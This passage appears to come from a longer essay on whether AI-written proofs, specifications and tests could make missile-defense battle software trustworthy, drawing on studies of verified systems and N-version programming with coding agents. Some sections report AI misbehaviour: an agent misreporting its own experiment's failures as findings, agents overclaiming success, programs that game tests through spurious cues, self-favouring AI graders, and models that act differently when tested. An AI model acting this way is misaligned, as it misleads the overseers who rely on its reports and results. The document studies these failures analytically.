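Parnas explained that engineers need the information about the enemy to decide how the software recognises a target, how often it samples the sensors and how it filters out noise. If the engineers guessed wrong, he expected "subtle but fatal errors".

The argument does not justify its step from "not certain" to "not trustworthy". People trust bridges even though the designers do not know the worst storm a bridge will face, and Parnas himself asked only for an acceptably low probability of a catastrophic flaw. The comparison with bridges is limited, however, because an enemy, unlike a storm, would look for the system's weak points.

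McCarthy drew the opposite conclusion from the missing specification. In his drafts of July 1985 he called the requirements "completely undetermined", because nobody had yet chosen the devices that would detect and destroy the missiles. He thought this left the critics with only general arguments. That was fair about the American equipment, since research would eventually establish what it could do, but research on American lasers would not reveal what was inside a Soviet missile.

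### A valid proof and a failed defense

Suppose engineers believe that warheads cool by at most 2 degrees a minute and decoys by at least 4. Their sensors are accurate to within half a degree. They write a routine that labels an object a warhead if its measured cooling is below 3, and a decoy otherwise.

The proof is short. A warhead's reading is at most 2.5 and a decoy's is at least 3.5, so the routine labels both correctly. A proof checker accepts this, and no test on objects that fit the assumptions can contradict it.

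The enemy then attacks with 100 warheads and 2,000 balloons, using heaters to keep the balloons cooling at 1 degree a minute. The balloons' readings fall between 0.5 and 1.5, so the routine labels every balloon a warhead. A defense with 1,000 interceptors that never miss could fire ten at each warhead if it could tell which objects were warheads. Because it can't, it fires one at each of 1,000 of the 2,100 objects. On average it destroys about 48 warheads, and about 52 get through.

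The proof established that the labels are right if decoys cool by at least 4 degrees a minute. The decoys in this attack did not cool that fast, but the checker would still accept the proof.

The engineers could omit the assumption and require correct labels for any warhead and any decoy. No program could meet that specification with these sensors, because a warhead and a heated balloon can produce the same reading and the routine has to give both the same label. An AI system that attempted the proof would be unable to complete it for this reason. The failed proof would reveal the assumption, which would be hidden in the number 3 in ordinary code, and intelligence analysts would then know what they need to find out.

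People who work on program proof now put the main difficulty roughly where Parnas did, in the specification. Kleppmann expected that once AI wrote the proofs, the challenge would be knowing whether the proved properties were the ones people cared about. In September 2026 Tolmach and Klaus wrote that the bottleneck had already moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, reminded enthusiasts that they need to have a property before they can verify it.

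AI might help when engineers know what they want but express it wrongly, when they overlook a case they would have recognised if someone had mentioned it, or when they lack a fact about the enemy.

### Putting a clear intention into formal language

Many requirements concern what must happen over time. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Wayne's example is a set of traffic lights that must always have at most one green light.

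*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether off-the-shelf language models could translate requirements from ordinary English into linear temporal logic after seeing a few examples. They performed perfectly or nearly so on 11 of 15 requirements. The models did well when a requirement clearly stated the condition, the response and the period it applied to. The study recommends that people check complex requirements containing an implication ("if... then").

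Implications are easy to get backwards. For example, the correct translation of "fire at an object only if it is hostile" is "always, if the system fires at an object, the object is hostile". A careless translation is "always, if an object is hostile, the system fires at it". The second version would allow the system to shoot down a friendly rocket, and a program that did so could still be proved to satisfy it.

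An error like this is easier to catch than one that leaves the specification too weak. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a small model generating programs with formal specifications. In 60 cases the specification was too weak to express what the program was meant to do, in 51 the verifier could not complete the proof, and in 4 the specification was trivial. The 51 are less worrying because the verifier rejected them, whereas a weak specification passes verification. The sample contained only failures, so it does not show how often the model failed, and current models are much stronger.

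Fifteen requirements is also a small number, and *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) listed ambiguity and adaptation to specialised fields among the unsolved problems. But language models have improved fastest at this kind of work, and an engineer can have the formula translated back into plain English, as Gist's users did in the 1980s. Translating a clearly stated intention into a formula no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

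### What the authors of proved systems left out

The best evidence on forgotten cases predates AI-written proofs. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Each spreads its work over several computers, as battle management software would. Reading and testing the code revealed 16 bugs across the three systems.

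| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the program to the network, disk or users | 11 | Verdi assumed that one read from the network would return a whole request |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's did not require the system to carry out a repeated request only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | A fault made IronFleet's tools report that any program had passed |

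Thirteen of the 16 bugs came from a wrong specification or a wrong assumption about the program's environment. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code could make a server crash or hang.

IronFleet's program contained code to ignore repeated requests, but its specification did not mention this behavior. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not think their definition of correctness included this property. In a missile defense system without such code, a station that resends an order because it has heard no reply could launch two interceptors instead of one. Two competent teams might disagree about whether the specification had ruled that out.

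The study also gives strong evidence in favour of proof. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved systems' protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. A sample of one year's bug reports from four unproved systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The totals are not comparable, because the proved systems were research prototypes and the others were large products in daily use. Finding no protocol bugs is still significant, because protocols are notoriously hard to get right.

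Later cases look similar. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes an attack on lean-zip, the compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct. A Claude agent ran lean-zip on about 105 million inputs and found no memory errors in the proved code. It did find one in the software that runs Lean programs. It also crashed lean-zip's archive reader with a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. The agents that built lean-zip had proved nothing about the archive reader.

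Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), a consultancy's account of its own work, reports five findings in the code of a company that advertises its cryptographic library as formally verified. One would let an attacker disrupt the software while it decrypted data. Proof checkers can also contain errors. In July 2026 Lean's kernel and a separate checker both accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A researcher traced the error to the kernel three days later.

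The existing proofs did not cover most of these faults. Engineers can extend proofs to cover an archive reader or a network connection, and AI makes that practical. But a missile defense would still depend on sensors to observe the physical world, and the enemy would try to deceive them.

### AI that looks for missing cases

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents write the specification of an existing program. The agents read the code, comments, tests and users' complaints, and infer rules that should always hold. They must cite evidence for each rule. They then write a simplified model of the program in TLA+, a specification language, and compare the model with recordings of the real program. A model checker searches the model's possible states for one that breaks a rule. Finally, the agents try to make the real program fail in the same way.

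Specula found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 by the time of writing. A run took about one and a half to ten hours, while specifying a single system by hand had earlier taken the same researchers months. One of the bugs affects software that keeps copies of data on several computers. If the leading computer's disk stalls, the computer keeps signaling to the others that it is healthy, so they never choose a new leader and the group can no longer save anything. A damaged battle station could fail in the same way, and a person writing the specification could easily forget to rule this out.

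The agents also made two kinds of mistake that readers should expect in AI-written specifications. They tended to copy textbook rules even where a program deliberately did something else. When the model did not match the recordings, they sometimes loosened it until it did, and it then allowed behaviour the real program would never show. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this loosening by requiring every repaired model to pass the search for broken rules as well.

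Other tools check specifications more directly. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build formally verified software, describes an audit of its own specifications. Two contradicted each other about how to classify a character. Three more stated that an operation on bit strings preserved the length of the first string, but omitted the condition that both strings be equally long. The benchmark's builders corrected these faults.

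Mutation testing is a way to find rules missing from a specification. A tool makes small changes to a proved program and runs the verifier again. If a changed version still passes, the specification probably lacks something. This would have exposed the gap in the first specification of `assign`, which an empty plan satisfied. Fonseca and colleagues built such a tool after finding the IronFleet omission, and *MutDafny* (2025) applied the method to 118,458 pairs of original and altered programs.

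Writing a specification also helps in itself. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that developers found many bugs while specifying a system they had already tested extensively. One bug was in how votes were counted when the group of computers changed. It had done no harm because operators happened to add and remove computers one at a time. An SDI system could not rely on that, because an attack could destroy several stations at once.

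AI can also look for violations of rules that nobody has written down. *FM-Agent* (2026) reports 522 new bugs in four systems, three of which their developers had already tested well. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such faults, and the simplest worked best.

This is good evidence that AI can find omissions, including some that experts missed for years. But each method needs something to compare the specification with. Specula used working programs and their users' complaints, Vero used other specifications, and mutation testing uses the program itself. SDI's engineers could have compared their specification with their code, but both would have come from the same beliefs about Soviet decoys. In the cooling example, the specification and the routine agree. Mutation testing would find nothing wrong,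 because any change that mislabelled a fast-cooling decoy would fail verification, and no rule covers slow-cooling ones.

### Facts that nobody has

A current language model asked how an enemy might defeat a cooling test would probably suggest heated balloons at once. Engineers could also have AI agents design thousands of decoys within a missile's payload limit, try each against the software in simulation, and widen the specification whenever one succeeded. This would turn some apparent ignorance about the enemy into ordinary forgotten cases. Parnas did not consider this kind of search, which is probably the most useful thing AI could do for the specification.

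Still, a list of possible decoys does not show which ones the enemy has built. Covering all of them may also be impossible, as with the warhead hidden inside an ordinary balloon. AI might prove that no program could label every object on the list correctly. That proof would not supply the missing specification, but it would be valuable because a government could learn before spending the money that it needed different sensors or a less ambitious goal.

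Better intelligence on the enemy would help. AI could extract more from recordings of enemy test flights than people can, but it could not extract information about anything the enemy never flew. More reasoning power also could not supply facts that do not exist yet, and some may not exist until the morning of the attack, when the enemy can choose among several kinds of decoy.

### Requirements that do not mention the enemy

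The second step of Parnas's argument is too broad, because some important requirements apply whatever the enemy does. For example, Anthropic's proofs that programs cannot crash did not require anyone to predict the inputs.

Missile defense software could have similar requirements, such as never ordering a shot at an object marked as a friendly launch. Engineers could prove that the software would obey this rule in every possible attack. The proof would still depend on the mark being on the right object, and a tracking program might confuse two rockets that passed close together. But engineers control the friendly rocket, so they can give it a transmitter with a secret code and require the software to check for the signal before firing. Horning reported in Neumann's newsletter that when he visited the SDIO panel, someone suggested that the worst a runaway system could do was to intercept an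 innocent launch or satellite. A proved rule of this kind would make such an interception much less likely.

Deadlines are harder, because the attacker decides how many objects to launch, but designers can limit how many the software processes. If it processes at most 100,000 objects in each cycle and ignores the rest, engineers can prove that it finishes on time in any attack, as long as the computers keep working. But the software then has to choose which objects to ignore, and choosing well depends on telling warheads from decoys.

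These proofs would be worth having, especially in peacetime, when an accidental shot could start a crisis. But they mostly establish what the system will not do. A program that never fired would never hit a friendly rocket, use an interceptor twice or miss a deadline.

Nobody could fully test Martin Moore's software for destroying errant missiles at Cape Canaveral without deliberately destroying a missile, but he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example is a good reply to anyone who thinks software must go through a real emergency before people can trust it. However, the range's engineers could write the specification because they controlled the launches and knew which rockets they were launching and where each was supposed to go.

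### Wider assumptions and lower goals

Engineers can also specify a range of threats. In the cooling example, they might measure wobble and radar reflection as well, and prove that the software rejects any decoy that clearly differs from a warhead in at least one of the three. Adding a heater would then not be enough, because the enemy would need decoys that matched a warhead in all three, and these would be heavier.

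Suppose the attack comes from ten missiles, each able to carry 200 kilograms of decoys along with its ten warheads. If a heated balloon weighs 1 kilogram, the enemy can bring 2,000. If a decoy that passes all three tests weighs 5 kilograms, the enemy can bring only 400. A defense with 1,000 interceptors could then fire two at each of the 500 objects, 400 decoys and 100 warheads, without telling them apart. This argument depends on how much a rocket can lift, which the defenders can estimate much better than the enemy's plans. It fails if the enemy finds a lighter way to copy a warhead, or disguises the warheads as decoys.

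The other possibility is to accept a partial defense. The SDIO panel was moving in that direction. In its minutes for 12 August 1985, which Horning quoted, the panel accepted some uncertainty as an inherent part of the system and called defining the requirements "a difficult task when one is not quite sure what one wants".

A lower goal tolerates more errors, but the specification still contains an assumption about the enemy. If the goal is to stop 40 of 100 warheads, the defense that could not recognise heated balloons still met it by stopping about 48. If the enemy could lift 10,000 of these balloons, the defense would stop about 10. By the Office of Technology Assessment's definition, that is a catastrophic failure for a system whose designers expected it to stop all 100. A partial defense is easier to justify if the government treats any warheads it stops as a bonus and does not base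 other decisions on a particular number.

### The attacker's software

McCarthy also wrote in his drafts that the enemy's "penetration aids", the devices meant to get warheads past a defense, would involve programs that were hard to debug too. He gave this only one sentence, but it deserves an answer because critics tended to compare a fallible defense with an attack in which everything worked.

A bus that released warheads and decoys in a planned order would need reliable software, and so would a warhead that manoeuvred to avoid interceptors. Soviet engineers could not have rehearsed against the real American defense, just as the Americans could not have rehearsed against the real attack. The Soviet engineers would have had to guess what the American sensors measured and how the software used those measurements. For example, a decoy designed to defeat a cooling test would be no use against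 a defense that relied on radar.

But the attacker has the easier problem. A decoy such as a heated balloon needs little or no software. The attacker can fly its decoys past its own sensors and correct the faults over several years, though the other side may learn something by watching. It can also load several kinds of decoy and succeed even if only one kind works. Most importantly, much of the attacker's specification concerns its own equipment, such as when the bus should release each object and at what speed. AI that writes software from a clear specification and proves it correct would therefore help the attacker with that part of its job at least as much as it helped the defender.

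McCarthy's point is stronger as an argument about deterrence. Soviet leaders who doubted their own decoys might hesitate to attack, even if the defense was worse than they feared. American leaders could not safely count on Soviet faults, because they would have had access to neither the Soviet programs nor the decoys.

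## Using AI to test and debug software written by AI

An AI system that wrote battle management software would probably debug it too, as Major Worden expected. Coding agents already test their own programs as they work, and they can run far more tests than a human team. The tests would miss more errors if the simulated battles didn't resemble a real one, or if the AI that checked the program made the same mistakes as the AI that wrote it.

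### How many tests are enough

Suppose a program fails at random in 1 percent of battles. Its chance of getting through 300 simulated battles in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent. If a program passes all 300 tests, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent.

The same reasoning works for any number of tests. After *n* tests without a failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible satisfies (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure to show that the failure rate is under 0.1 percent, and about three million to show that it is under one in a million.

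If the program fails a test and engineers repair it, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, must start counting passed tests again. AI makes this much easier, because agents can repair the fault and rerun all the tests overnight.

For software that runs all the time, such as an aircraft's controls, even cheap testing is not enough. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 million hours would take 300 million hours of faultless operation, or about 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* concluded that statistical methods cannot establish such reliability because they would need far too much testing. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

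Missile defense is easier in this respect, because the software would fight a single battle of about half an hour. Simulating 3,000 such battles in real time would take 1,500 hours, or about two months, if one computer could simulate a whole battle. Rycroft (1985) reported in *Star Wars* that James Fletcher, who had led the 1983 study of missile defense, thought an adequate test would take fifty million debugging runs. At half an hour each, 10,000 computers could finish them in about 15 weeks. A national defense program could afford many times that much computing, so the number of tests is no longer much of an obstacle.

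### What a million simulated battles would show

The 3/n rule applies only if the tests are independent and drawn at random from the battles the system might face. An AI system can easily generate a million battles that look different but test only a few things. Suppose its attacks use 40 decoy designs, and the defense fails only when it misreads a design. Testing each design 25,000 times shows little more about how the defense would handle new designs than testing it once. For that purpose, the million battles count as about 40 tests, so the rule's upper limit on the failure rate is 3/40, or 7.5 percent. Even this limit assumes that the enemy's designers draw on the same range of ideas as the AI.

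An attack of a kind that the simulation leaves out altogether is a bigger problem. If *q* is the probability of such an attack, the chance that the defense fails is:

(1 − q) × failure rate in simulated kinds of attack + q × failure rate in other kinds

If the software gets through a million simulated battles without failing, its failure rate in attacks of the kinds simulated is probably below about 0.0003 percent. But if there is a 10 percent chance that a real attack will be of some other kind, and the software fails in every such attack, its overall chance of failure is still about 10 percent. Another billion simulated battles of the same kinds would not reduce it. Nobody could measure the chance of an attack of another kind, because it depends on what the enemy decides to build.

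In his July 1985 drafts, McCarthy proposed simulated environments "even more demanding than the real world is expected to be". This works well for difficulties that vary in quantity, such as the number of warheads or the share of satellites lost. If planners expect 100,000 decoys and the program can cope with 200,000, it has a margin of safety. It works less well for surprises, because doubling the number of ordinary balloons in a simulated attack does not make it more like an attack with heated balloons.

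AI could also search for attacks that beat the software instead of drawing attacks at random. This would usually find faults faster, but the 3/n rule would no longer apply, because the tests would not be a random sample. A long search that found nothing would be reassuring only to the extent that the testers trusted the search.

Cheap software would also let engineers build a full prototype just to test it. In an account of his visit to the SDIO panel, which Neumann published, Horning argued that the panel would learn much only from a full-scale prototype with all its functions, and that such a prototype would also reveal surprising consequences of the specification. In 1985, that would have meant writing the whole battle management program just to find its faults. If agents can write ten million lines cheaply, engineers could build a complete version, run it in simulation for a year and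 throw it away.

### Two systems that nobody could fully test

Supporters of SDI could point to important software that had worked without a complete test. McCarthy's main example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching. In his July drafts, he said it was about as long as the SDI program was expected to be, 10 million instructions, and more complex in structure. AT&T had never tested it from end to end, he wrote, "yet the program worked when it was turned on". In a statement dated ten days later, McCarthy put its length at close to 50 million lines, without explaining the difference.

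Like a missile defense, the telephone network is large, links many computers, and must keep working when some of them fail. But AT&T knew from long experience how people use telephones, and it could replace its exchanges a few at a time while the rest of the network kept working. McCarthy's account is also hard to reconcile with what the switching engineers told Congress, which was that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first installed.

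In January 1990, a fault in a software update made AT&T's long-distance switches crash repeatedly for about nine hours, and roughly half the calls did not get through. The fault was in the code for recovering from failures. When a switch restarted and signaled that it was working again, its messages could crash neighboring switches, which ran the same program. A missile defense would depend heavily on recovery code, since an attack would keep knocking out parts of its network.

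Martin Moore's range safety system at Cape Canaveral is a closer comparison, because it was designed to destroy errant missiles. Moore wrote in Neumann's newsletter that thousands of people could die if it failed to stop one, while destroying a Space Shuttle by mistake would be "equally unthinkable". The system had to work the first time anyone needed it. Moore attributed his confidence to fault-tolerant software techniques and the quality of the engineers, but did not claim that failure was impossible. He also observed that nobody could fully test the software of the existing early warning system.

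The range's engineers knew each rocket's planned path and normally dealt with only one rocket at a time, and a safety officer decided whether to destroy it. Ordinary launches also let them regularly check much of the equipment. Engineers could not have checked an SDI system this way, because there would have been no routine missile attacks.

Moore expected that sooner or later some system would get life-and-death authority over the whole planet. He feared that if first-rate people refused to work on such systems, second-rate people would build them. His fear is a good reason to improve the methods, but it doesn't show that they were already good enough.

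A well-tested program might also get through its only battle with errors still in it. If 100 faults remain and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the program fail in a given battle, the program will get through about 99 percent of battles. This argument is fair for faults triggered by chance events, but weaker when an enemy is trying to create situations the designers did not expect.

### When the author and the checker make the same mistake

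Suppose a program could contain 1,000 different faults, and the AI system that writes it overlooks 10 percent of them, leaving 100 in the program. A second AI system that reviews the code also overlooks 10 percent of the 1,000 possible faults. If the faults it overlooks are unrelated to those the first system overlooks, it catches 90 of the 100 and leaves 10. If both systems overlook exactly the same faults, the second catches none of them.

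The reviewer would score 90 percent on a general test in both cases. To predict how much it will help, engineers need to know how often it catches the particular faults that the author tends to leave. Adding reviewers that miss the same faults would not help.

A simulator can share an error with the program it tests. For example, an AI system might write both and treat the Earth as a perfect sphere in each. The Earth bulges at the equator, and over 20 minutes the extra pull can shift a coasting warhead by several kilometres. The program would predict the wrong position, the simulator would put the warhead there, and the simulated interceptor would hit it every time. One real test flight would probably expose this mistake, but it would not expose a shared mistake about an enemy decoy unless the testers happened to build the same decoy.

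### Twenty-seven programs for launching an interceptor

The best-known evidence about shared errors comes from an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. They tested whether programs written separately fail independently, as N-version programming assumes. In this method, several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides each answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 times and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in a million.

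The program they chose performs a small part of missile defense. It takes a set of radar points as input and checks 15 conditions to determine whether to launch an interceptor. Many of the conditions are geometrical, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. Other inputs specify how to combine the 15 results into a decision.

Twenty-seven graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities each wrote a version in Pascal, without discussing it with one another. Every version had to pass 200 tests. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026), a blog post about the experiment, explains that each version got its own randomly generated set, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million inputs chosen to represent realistic use. A version failed on an input if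 any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs differed from those of a reference program.

Each program was right on more than 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On a couple of inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson concluded that these programs did not fail independently, and that reliability predictions that assume independence might be much too optimistic.

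Later analysis traced most of the coinciding failures to a few mistakes, especially in the geometry. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and students who had worked separately, without copying one another, went wrong in the same places.

This was one small program written by students. The result means that engineers cannot reliably calculate a combined failure rate by multiplying the versions' failure rates together, though separate versions may still be useful. For SDI, it undermined the hope that enough independent programs could make up for the weaknesses of each.

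### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 never delivered the required program, 5 crashed immediately and 4 gave wrong answers.

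Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs, including all 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex. By the 3/n rule, each of the 27 probably has a failure rate below about three in a million on inputs like these. This is strong evidence that AI can write small programs of this kind very well, and more capable models have come out since.

Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures were independent. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, they found 419 coinciding failures each in Python, Rust and Pascal.

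The main cause was that many of the programs calculated the wrong circle. One condition depends on the smallest circle that contains three points, but these programs used the circle that passes through all three. Suppose two points are 10 kilometres apart and the third is 1 kilometre to the side of their midpoint. The smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5 kilometres, while the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. The points therefore fit inside a circle with a radius of 6 kilometres, but the faulty programs would calculate that they don't.

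The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch this. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92 percent chance of passing 200 random tests.

Using models from different companies only slightly reduced shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that had each failed at least once. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs (65 percent) when they came from the same coding tool, and in 87 of 158 pairs (55 percent) when they came from different tools. The figure for programs in different languages was also 55 percent.

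Some disagreements arose because the specification did not make clear which of two angles a program should measure. The two are equivalent in exact mathematics, but the program compares numbers with a small tolerance for rounding, so the choice changed the answer in very close cases. An AI reviewer that read the specification the same way as the program's author would see nothing wrong.

Ron and colleagues also tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, using majority vote to decide each group's output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

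The improvement is worth having, but it is much smaller than it would have been if the programs had failed independently. In that case, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests. Voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes but left the shared one, and the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419.

The result for Codex suggests that a better model may help more than a second opinion. But Ron and colleagues could identify the faultless programs only because they had a reference program that gave the right answer for every input. If the reference program and all 48 versions had contained the same misreading of the specification, the experiment would have recorded no failure. People can check a reference program for geometry by hand, and Ron and colleagues tested theirs on 82 known difficult cases. A reference program for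 recognising enemy decoys, however, would be based on the defenders' own beliefs about those decoys.

The study used only one specification, and one program from each combination of model, tool and language. The specification is decades old, and Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as a possible reason for the shared failures. Models might share fewer failures on a new problem, or more on a harder one.

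### How reliable AI reviewers are

AI reviewers find many real faults, as Specula's agents did in existing programs, but for a missile defense, the number of faults remaining matters more than the number found.

Engineers can estimate how many faults are left in a program by comparing the lists of faults found by two reviewers. Suppose one finds 60 faults, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If the two work independently, the second probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 100. Together they found 80, so about 20 remain. But suppose the program also contains 100 faults of a kind that neither reviewer can recognise. The lists would be the same, and engineers would still estimate that 20 faults remained when the real number was 120.

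Researchers can also measure how well a reviewer finds faults by planting known ones, as they did with four defects in the payment software. AI can now plant thousands, which would make the measurement more precise. The result would still depend on whether the planted faults resembled the real ones, and the faults an AI system plants may be the ones that AI reviewers find most easily.

An AI reviewer must also judge its own code fairly. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study in which Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own output and could make it worse. Engineers therefore should not assume that a more capable model will judge its own code more fairly. Hiding who wrote the code might help, though a model may still favour code written in its own style.

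A fair reviewer also needs good judgment. The research group Epoch AI gives models some of its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met that standard, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

An AI tester can mistake a flaw in its test for a flaw in what it is testing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An AI system testing a missile defense could similarly blame the battle management software for failures caused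 by a badly configured simulated sensor, or credit it with stopping an attack that the simulator had made too easy.

These tasks included graphic design and planning research, which are quite different from checking code. Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended tasks that required judgment. This suggests that AI is likely to be better at running tests than at deciding whether they cover the right things.

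Models' reports of their own success also need checking. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human technique's improvement, and according to the article's subtitle, AI "will claim otherwise".

### Passing the tests instead of doing the task

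An agent that keeps changing a program until it passes its tests may produce one that lacks the ability the tests were meant to measure. Suppose a simulator always releases decoys exactly two seconds apart but releases warheads at irregular intervals. The agent might write a program that labels objects by the timing of their release. The program would get every simulated battle right without using heat or radar reflections. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a reviewer who looked only at the score would not notice.

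The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the latest models still have this problem, writing in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user intended. This is one experienced user's judgment rather than a measurement of how often it happens. If he is right, using one AI system to grade another's missile defense software could reward code that looks convincing to the grader. Some models also detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use.

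Engineers can reduce the problem by keeping some of the tests secret, as García-Carrasco and colleagues did with their control programs. But if the agent had relied on release times, secret battles from the same simulator would not reveal it, because their decoys would also appear every two seconds. The engineers would need a simulator that another team had built independently, or recordings of real objects in flight. Recordings of American test flights would expose the fault in the timing rule.
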